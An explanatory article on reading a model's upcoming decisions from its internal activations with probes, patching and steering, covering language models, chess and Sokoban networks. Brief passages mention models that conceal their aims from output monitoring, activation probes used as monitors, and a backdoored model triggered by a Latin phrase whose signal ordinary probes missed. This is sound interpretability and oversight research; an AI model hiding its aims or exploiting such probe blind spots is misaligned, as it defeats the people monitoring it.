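# Reading a language model's upcoming decisions from its internal activations

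## What does it mean to read a decision before it is output?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before it writes the first piece of a reply, it processes the whole prompt, which produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, that researchers can record. Researchers increasingly study how much these activations reveal about what the model will do next, such as whether it will answer yes or no, call a search tool or reply directly, or comply with a request or refuse it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns from recorded activations to predict the model's behaviour.

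This literature uses "decision" loosely to mean any feature of the output that an observer could check once the output exists. The term does not imply that the model deliberated.

Part of the interest comes from people who oversee AI systems. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that monitoring outputs alone could be insufficient, because a model that conceals its aims might give no sign of them in what it writes. Probes also add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work at Google DeepMind contributed to the probes that Google uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. Those probes classify prompts as harmful or harmless rather than forecasting Gemini's reply.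 Both tasks use the same kind of probe, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

Forecasts could also save computation. If the prompt's activations already settle the answer, the model need not write a long explanation before giving it. Ashok and May (2025) applied this idea to text classification in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. When a probe was confident about the answer the model would give, their system returned that answer and stopped; otherwise the model wrote its explanation as usual. They set the confidence threshold on separate data so that confident forecasts would be right about 90 percent of the time. Across 27 datasets, the system reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65 percent on average and lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on any dataset.

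Decision theorists have long argued about how an agent should choose when a predictor has already inspected it and forecast its choice, most famously in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor can actually inspect a language model.

### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while words in other languages break into more pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

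Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program that runs the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. This is called sampling. Suppose it picks "all". The program appends "all" to the text and runs the model again, which now gives 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your". The program repeats this until the reply is complete, so the input for each token includes everything the model has written so far.

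A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. The network gives each token w a raw score s(w), and the program converts the scores to probabilities at temperature T with the softmax formula:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. Take the four words above as the whole vocabulary and their probabilities as the result at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Raising T to 2 flattens the list to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Both extremes have a cost, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note: peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. At the limit of zero temperature the program always takes the likeliest token, and the same prompt should then give the same reply every time.

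In nearly all current models, the network that produces the scores is a transformer, a stack of layers that each perform the same kind of arithmetic. Producing one token normally takes a pass through every layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives the example of a 28-layer model, which runs all 28 layers for each token, and describes how to stop the pass early when the upper layers would change nothing.

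The pass begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Each layer then makes two additions to the list at every position. An attention step brings in information from the lists at earlier positions, and a feedforward step (also known as an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) does further processing on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

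h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feedforward update

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information from an early layer can stay available to later ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the matrices in full.

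An activation, in what follows, is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position.

### Why the last prompt token

Attention in these models lets a token's activation depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last position of the input is therefore the only one with access to all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) points out. The network computes the activations at that position, at every layer, before the program samples the first token of the reply, so a prediction from them is a forecast in the ordinary sense.

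A forecast is more interesting the further ahead the predicted event lies. If the whole reply is a single "yes" or "no", the last layer's activation must contain the answer, because the network's final step converts that activation into the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It is therefore unsurprising that a probe can predict the reply. The case worth studying is behaviour that comes dozens or thousands of tokens later.

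The standard example is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to write it. Ashok and May ask a model whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it, and tell it to explain before answering. Its reply opens with "Osteoclasts are cells that break down bone tissue" and reaches "Answer: B" two sentences later. The first word of the reply fits either option. Ashok and May take the activation at the colon that ends the prompt, before the model has written that word, and test whether a probe can predict the B.

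At a given layer, the activation at the last prompt token is the same each time the model runs on a given prompt. Sampling above zero temperature can still produce different replies, so the best possible forecast from that activation may only give the probability of each decision.

### The recipe

Most studies in this area follow the same five steps.

1. Run the model on several hundred or several thousand prompts that pose the same kind of choice, and let it finish its reply to each.
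2. For every prompt, save the activation at a fixed layer and a fixed position, usually the last prompt token.
3. Label each prompt with what the model went on to do.
4. Fit a probe that predicts the label from the activation. The model's own weights stay frozen.
5. Test the probe on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, give a clean example of reading a decision before it is output. They asked five small open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the residual stream at the final colon. They used 500 questions from each task to fit probes and 500 to test them. The models answered by choosing option A or option B, so they shuffled which option meant "yes" and labelled each answer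 by its meaning rather than its letter. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by detecting a bias toward the letter A.

The labels in step 3 must be the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes, because a probe that finds the correct answer may not predict what the model will output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 80 yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, an existing benchmark of causal reasoning. The premises of these questions contradict common sense, for instance by describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9 percent of the time. The models' outputs matched that answer between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time, so the probe would have predicted them about as well as a coin flip.

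Researchers don't know in advance which layer to use. Ashok and May found that early layers forecast poorly and that the choice between middle and late layers depended on the dataset. Researchers commonly fit many probes and compare them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, and trained a separate probe at every fourth layer and at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends. If researchers use the test prompts to pick the best of many probes, its test score will slightly overstate how well it predicts. Cox and colleagues report the test score of whichever layer did best, but with 500 test questions the overstatement is probably small.

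### Four kinds of probe

The simplest probe comes from subtraction. Average the activations of all the prompts where the model went on to say yes, average those where it went on to say no, and take the difference. That gives a direction w, and a new activation x gets a score equal to its dot product with w:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no),  score(x) = w · x

This is the difference-of-means probe. A high score means that x lies towards the "yes" side.

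Suppose each activation has only two numbers, though a real model's has thousands. If the "yes" activations average (2.5, 1.5) and the "no" activations average (0.5, 1.5), subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, 0). The second number gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups. The threshold is the score of the point midway between the averages, (1.5, 1.5), which is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 3.0. A new prompt with activation (1.9, 0.4) scores 2 × 1.9 + 0 × 0.4 = 3.8, which is above 3.0, so the probe predicts "yes".

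Researchers compute the score in different ways. Cox and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between x and w, which ignores the activation's length. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe another version that also corrects for how widely activations spread in each direction, so that a gap between the averages counts for less where activations vary a lot.

A logistic probe has a similar form but learns its direction:

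P(yes | x) = σ(w · x + b),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the probe predicts "yes" when the result is at least 0.5. Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. With w = (2, 0) and b = −3, the toy activation gets σ(0.8), or about 0.69, though fitting a logistic probe would not generally give exactly these values of w and b. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression optimises its direction to separate the groups across all the training activations.

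Both of these are linear probes, since each computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum and detect patterns that no single direction captures. An attention probe uses the activations at many token positions at once. It learns one set of weights that determines how much each token counts and another that scores each token, and outputs the weighted average of the scores.

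The choice of probe can greatly affect the result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested probes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, using multiple-choice exam questions. An attention probe predicted the model's final answer with 87.98 percent accuracy, while a linear probe reached 31.85 percent, barely above chance. A linear probe's low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. A powerful probe, however, might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. To check this, the study also trained an attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.24 percent. This is evidence against the idea that the probe succeeds through flexibility alone, although a probe may still be detecting only the subject of the question, not a choice.

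### Scoring a probe

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose that in the toy case we test the probe on five prompts. The model says yes to three of them, which score 3.8, 4.6 and 2.7, and no to the other two, which score 0.9 and 3.2. That makes six pairs of one "yes" prompt and one "no" prompt. The "yes" prompt scores higher in every pair except 2.7 against 3.2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Yet with the threshold at 3.0, the probe forecasts only three of the five answers correctly. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks "yes" prompts above "no" prompts, not the percentage of forecasts that come true, and whoever uses the probe still has to choose a threshold.

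Choosing a threshold is the hard part when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something alarming once in 10,000 prompts, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall at that rate, which is the share of real cases a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. They also tested probes fitted with only one to ten examples of the behaviour. Adding all the available ordinary examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the AUROC of the better probes by 0.045 on a spam-detection task and by 0.055 on a test of honesty. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and they caution that detecting it does not guarantee success with subtler misbehaviour.

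### Intervening on the activations

A probe only observes. To find out whether the model relies on what a probe detects, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input. Kulumba and colleagues used it on a model with a planted backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. The method takes three runs. The clean run contains the phrase, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupt run they scramble the phrase with noise, and the model stays in English. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that at a single place they insert the saved activation from the clean run. They then compare how strongly each run favours French over English, using the gap D between the average scores of typical French and English tokens:

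recovery = (D(patched) − D(corrupt)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupt)) × 100%

If the clean run favours French by 6 points, the corrupt run favours English by 2 and the patched run favours French by 4, then patching one activation gives a recovery of (4 + 2) / (6 + 2), or 75 percent.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction w often comes from a difference-of-means probe. The new activation is x + αw, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers the opposite way. In the toy case, α = 1 moves the average "no" activation exactly onto the average "yes" activation. Actual experiments tend to use much larger values. Esakkiraja and colleagues mostly use strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and in the toy case a strength of 4 would move (0.5, 1.5) to (8.5, 1.5), far outside anything the network normally produces. A change that large can disrupt the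 model in general, so a changed answer means little without a comparison. For comparison, Cox and colleagues also steer with random directions of the same length at right angles to w.

Researchers use sparse features to try to split an activation into parts that a person can name, because a single number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders, which imitate one feedforward step of the model using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In the notation of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the transcoder takes the step's input h, computes a sparse list of features z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and rebuilds the step's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training pushes most entries of z to zero and, ideally, leaves each feature responding to one concept. Researchers label a feature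 by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. They can then set it to zero, or make it several times larger, and see how the output changes. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, swaps such components into a whole model and draws a graph of which features drive which. The components are approximations, and one that closely reproduces a layer's output may still not reflect how the model computes it.

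### Decodable, used, transferable

Three questions apply to any claim that someone has read a model's decision early.

A behaviour is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations on prompts the probe has not seen. Decodability alone does not show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

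A model causally uses information if changing the activation that carries it changes the output in the predicted way. Decodable information can fail this test. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line of a rhyming couplet. In several large models the probes did well on the activation at the line break, yet patching that activation hardly altered the rhyme. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In the backdoored model, probes for French classified the activations as English through much of the network's upper half, although Kulumba and colleagues could prevent the switch to French by corrupting the last position at any layer. Those probes were trained on ordinary French sentences, and probes trained on the backdoor itself might have found the signal. How much we can conclude from a probe's failure to detect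 a signal therefore depends on the examples it was trained on.

High accuracy on held-out prompts doesn't show that a probe will transfer to prompts of another kind, because held-out prompts usually come from the same dataset as the training prompts and share their wording, subject and format. Ding and Zhang fitted a separate probe for each of five phrasings of the same questions, and every probe was at least 95 percent accurate. When they tested each probe on the other phrasings, average accuracy fell to 67 percent, and accuracy for some pairs of phrasings was no better than chance.

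## Can a network hold a plan it has not yet acted on?

Games and mazes are useful for studying plans because researchers can check what they decode. A chess puzzle has a known winning line, and in a maze or box-pushing game, researchers can compare a probe's predictions with the player's later moves. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, so text has no single correct answer to check against.

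A probe alone cannot show that a network is planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a planning network must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its present action. Decoding a future move provides evidence only about the first condition, and testing the other two requires interventions.

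### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines built on a neural network, normally combines its network with a tree search that plays out many continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied only the policy network, which takes a board and gives every legal move a probability in one pass. Any looking ahead must therefore happen inside the network. Without search, the network still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

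The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so each activation belongs to a square. Every square can attend to every other, since a board has no reading order. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores *future* moves on the squares those moves involve.

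They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both players that is at least three moves long (a "move" here is one player's turn). They removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because a shallow rule of thumb might be enough for those. They also removed the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect the network to represent the right line in those cases. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 percent) remained. This filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The effects described below are weaker in the other 17 percent.

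In one of these puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move wins because of this rook move, which comes two turns later.

To test whether the network uses information stored on such a square, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. To get a second board almost identical to the first, they made small random changes, such as adding or removing one piece, and kept those that strongly altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations with those from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each replacement reduced the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability.

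In the early layers the altered square mattered most, and in the last layers the landing square of the first move did. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

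Information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, which are separate channels with their own pattern of which positions read from which. Patching the heads one at a time singled out head 12 of layer 12, which often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight for that link to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

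There is also some evidence that Leela evaluates the moves it plans. It has attention heads that follow the legal moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move brought a rook to a square, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of that square, which should hide what the rook could do from there. In puzzles whose lines run past the third move, this kind of intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

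Only then did they decode the move itself. Their probe copies the form of an attention link. It takes the landing square t₁ of the first move from Leela's output and scores every square y as a candidate landing square t₃ for the third:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c]

Here h(y) is the activation at square y, and training fits the matrices U and V and the constant c. A matching probe then predicts the square the piece leaves. Accuracy peaks at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe is not computing the moves on its own.

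The 92 percent accuracy applies to puzzles that have one best line and that Leela solves, and the probe learned from the recorded solutions. The figure doesn't measure how well the probe would predict Leela's play in general. Leela outputs one move, and two turns later it starts again from the new board with no memory of the earlier pass, so it doesn't carry the decoded move forward. "Look-ahead" is a better term than "plan" here, since the network computes the future move only to choose the present one.

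### Longer lines and rival lines

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz studied that question and how far ahead Leela looks. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and gave each type a code. The knight puzzle above is a 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands elsewhere. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

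Sorting the puzzles by type showed that the mechanism is narrower than the averages suggest. Head 12 of layer 12 matters most in 112 puzzles and much less in the other types. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head has little effect. Results are also uneven in longer lines, where patching the landing square of the fifth move does substantial damage in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. Probes are less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they do poorly, though still better than on a random network. The network's lookahead seems to be limited to about seven moves, four of them by the player to move.

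To test whether Leela represents rival lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as would be expected if the network compared the two lines. Cruz does not think his results can separate real planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and their dependence on puzzle type is a reason for caution. A network could learn tactical patterns that include the squares of the follow-up moves, which would produce the same results as planning on familiar tactics. Unfamiliar kinds of positions would be a better test, which he leaves to future work.

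Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied rival moves in a newer version of Leela. They replaced both the feedforward and the attention steps with sparse approximations, and for each candidate move they found the features whose removal most changed its probability. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's two likeliest moves. On average, 7 percent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. In positions where Leela strongly favoured one move, the overlap fell to 1.6 percent. Largely separate sets of features therefore support competing moves within the same forward pass.

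### Watching a plan form in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban suits the question better than chess in one respect, because some networks that play it keep a memory from step to step, and a plan can persist in that memory while the player acts on it.

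In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained predictors to name an agent's next five actions and counted a forecast as right only if all five matched. One agent, MuZero, plans explicitly by searching through a learned simulation of the game. Given only the current board and action, the predictor was right 40 percent of the time, and adding MuZero's most-explored line of play raised this to 87 percent. Two other agents, IMPALA and DRC, do not produce an explicit plan. IMPALA is a standard network that tends to do badly at planning games, and DRC is a recurrent network that does well at them. Adding their activations improved the forecasts only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether those activations held plans or described the board in a form that was easier to learn from.

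Bush and colleagues answered this question for DRC. DRC's training is "model-free", meaning that it receives rewards for solving levels but no simulator or planning procedure. The version they studied has three layers and runs through them three times per move, with each run called a tick. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. A probe that used only the 32 activations at a square did far better than one that used the raw board. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares helped little, so the information about a square is stored mostly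 at that square's position.

When the probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes change. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked. In another, a box's route switched to a different target. To test whether this happened beyond a few examples, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The board did not change during those 15 extra ticks, yet the probes' forecasts of the agent's later behaviour kept improving, so the network was still working out where the agent would go.

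Bush and colleagues tested the intervention on hand-built levels with a short route and a long one. Without the intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the first step of the long route at the appropriate square. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent for random directions of similar size. Changing a box's route was harder. It worked in 56, 73 and 81 percent of attempts at the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 percent for random directions. The results for random directions varied widely from one set to the next, so the exact margins are uncertain, but the agent clearly uses what the probes detect.

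### One board, step by step

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and worked out much of a DRC network's procedure from its weights. A channel is one of the 32 numbers taken across the whole board. They found that many channels each stand for a direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. By their count, 59 of the network's 96 channels store parts of the route in this way. Erasing those channels' stored values at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5.

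The weights between channels, called kernels, determine how activity on one square affects neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues show how the kernels work together on a board where a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down.

At the first step, the input weights respond to the box and the target and activate a few direction channels near each. Traces of both routes are already visible, and "down" and "right" have nearly the same strength on the box's square. Extension kernels then lengthen the traces. If "box right" is active on a square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, because the push would put the box there. Other kernels extend traces backwards from the target, so the two ends grow towards each other. A third set handles turns by passing activity between the "right" and "down" channels. The weights for going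 straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to bend only when it cannot continue straight.

Squares that hold walls or targets send negative values into the direction channels, so the route's extension fades out there. When a route runs into an obstacle, the same kernels pass the negative values back along the route and erase it, which amounts to backtracking.

Neither route on this board hits an obstacle, so the network has two good routes and must settle on one. The direction channels on a square suppress each other until only the strongest stays active, which happens at the box during the next step. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, which breaks the tie, and the network keeps the route that goes down first. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels linking the two channels to zero on a similar board, both routes stayed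 active.

The same account explains why the agent prefers short routes. Each kernel extends a route only a few squares per tick, so a shorter route usually connects first, even though nothing in the channels measures length. Knowing the kernels also let the researchers fix the agent's failure on a 40×40 level. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, and it solved the level after they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4. They found the same kinds of kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts.

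Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force the agent into a different action by editing its memory, either in the channels or along probe directions. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3 percent of the time and editing along probe directions 82.5 percent. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They attribute the gap to the probes putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

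### Mazes: a goal or a map without a route

Earlier work on mazes shows something different from these results, though the two are sometimes grouped together. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to that corner.

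Researchers studying a maze-solving network found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer halfway through it track the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. The most likely action at the fork between the two destinations changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation, one of 32,768, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze, though the agent ignored some locations, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. These channels represent a goal without listing the turns that lead to it.

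Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to read a maze as a list of connected cells, followed by a start and an end, and write out the path. Sparse features after the first layer encoded whether two particular cells connect, which gave the model a map of the maze. Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make the model write a path through it. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well. The experiment shows that the model uses this map when it writes the path, but not whether the activations contain the whole route before the first step.

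Successful navigation alone is weak evidence that a network has planned a path. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) looked for path planning in a transformer that learns to reach rewards in a grid from its stored experience. The network navigated successfully, but the tests, which included cutting off access to memories of the places between the agent and the goal, gave no sign that it relied on planning a path in the usual sense.

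### When the network finds the winning move and plays another

In all the successful cases above, the network's output agreed with the plan. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a tool called the logit lens to search for positions where Leela's output did not agree with its plan.

The logit lens asks what a transformer would output if it stopped at layer ℓ. It takes the residual stream h(ℓ) and applies the network's own final step to it:

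P(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

W is the network's final matrix, and norm is the rescaling that comes just before it. The lens applies both to a layer's activations, as if every later layer added nothing. Unlike a probe, it isn't trained on labelled examples, so it cannot pick up a pattern that the network's own output step would miss. But it can miss information that only later layers can convert into an output. Some later versions train a correction at each layer to bring its reading closer to the final output. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this penalises the disagreements they wanted to find. Leela also rescales its residual stream inside every layer, so they kept those rescaling steps, set the later layers' other contributions to zero, and applied Leela's move-scoring step to all 64 squares.

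The result is a complete chess player at each layer. The players' tournament rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth, then jumped to 2268 at the output. Early layers favoured greedy captures and later ones favoured checks. Move rankings in the middle layers barely correlated with the final ranking, so a lens reading from there would predict the move poorly.

The right layer to read from can also change with a single network's settings, so a layer chosen under one setting may be too early under another. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. He raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500 without changing the weights and looked at forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. At the higher rating, the attention heads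 that supported a fork were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper, depending on the piece. The fork's score, read with the logit lens, also came close to its final value later in the network.

Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles that some intermediate layer solves but the output gets wrong, which they call forgotten puzzles. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required that Leela find the rest of the line with confidence once given the right first move. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one that neither captures nor gives check. About 46 percent of the lines end in checkmate.

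Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found that look-ahead still worked, which counts against the explanation that it breaks down there. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single attention link from that square to the first move's landing square reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. Probes decoded the third move of the winning line with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may exist because these positions are harder to decode, since probes on a random network also did worse on them.

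In its last layers, Leela shifts toward safe play, which means protecting the king and limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this preference causes the errors, the researchers found the direction in activation space that makes Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. After layer 13, they pushed the activations the opposite way by half their typical length. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, a much larger effect than random directions had.

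The steering is less specific than the 71.7 percent suggests. On the general set it recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before, and it made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had been getting right. Some of the gain must therefore come from making Leela play more boldly, which tends to help in puzzles. The gap between 62.4 and 34.4 still supports the view that the safe-play preference suppresses solutions the network has already found. These figures also imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten ones, so the override is uncommon even among tactical puzzles.

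Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that the full engine explores most in its search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move, so training did not reward the network's errors on them. A tendency that works well in ordinary games seems to carry over to rare positions where it is wrong.

The newer version of Leela that Lin and colleagues examined has a similar fault. In one position a queen capture on h7 gives checkmate, yet the network gave it 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Deleting one feature, which detects White's pawn on g2, raised the checkmate to 90.6 percent. The researchers traced the checkmate's low figure to features concerned with defence. This is a single case, but it comes from a different version of the network and a different method.

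The 92 percent probe result did not distinguish the line a network represents from the line it will play, and the forgotten puzzles show that these can differ. In those positions, a probe can correctly decode the continuation of the winning line, and the network can depend on that information, even though it plays a move from another line. Reading activations from later in the network helps less than one might expect, because in 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles the right move still ranked first after the final attention step, with only one feedforward step left before the output. A fair test of a forecaster therefore has to include positions in which the best line and the played move differ.

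## How far ahead do hidden states describe the coming text?

Language models allow a simpler test than games do. Once a model has written a passage, researchers can check how much of the later text they can predict from an earlier activation. Papers on this question often call activations "hidden states".

### Several tokens from one activation

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked whether the activation at a single position reveals tokens beyond the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". They wanted to know whether the activation at "in", which has to lead to "New", also contains "York".

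Researchers tried linear probes and also used the model itself as a decoder. They inserted the activation at the last position of a run on an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model continued with "New York". This worked poorly when the unrelated prompt was an ordinary phrase such as "Tell me something about", and much better when they optimised ten artificial prompt tokens to bring the information out.

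With this learned prompt, activations from the best layer predicted the token after next in more than 48 percent of 1,000 test cases. A baseline that uses only how often one token follows another got 20 percent. Linear probes at layer 14 scored between 20 and 30 percent for most types of token. The learned prompt did best on activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer.

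The 48 percent figure comes from favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The method's accuracy was 26 percent when the model was less than 30 percent confident in its next token, and 95 percent when it was more than 90 percent confident. The receiving run also gets "New" as input before it has to produce "York", so its output doesn't depend only on the transplanted activation. The tests stop at the fourth token.

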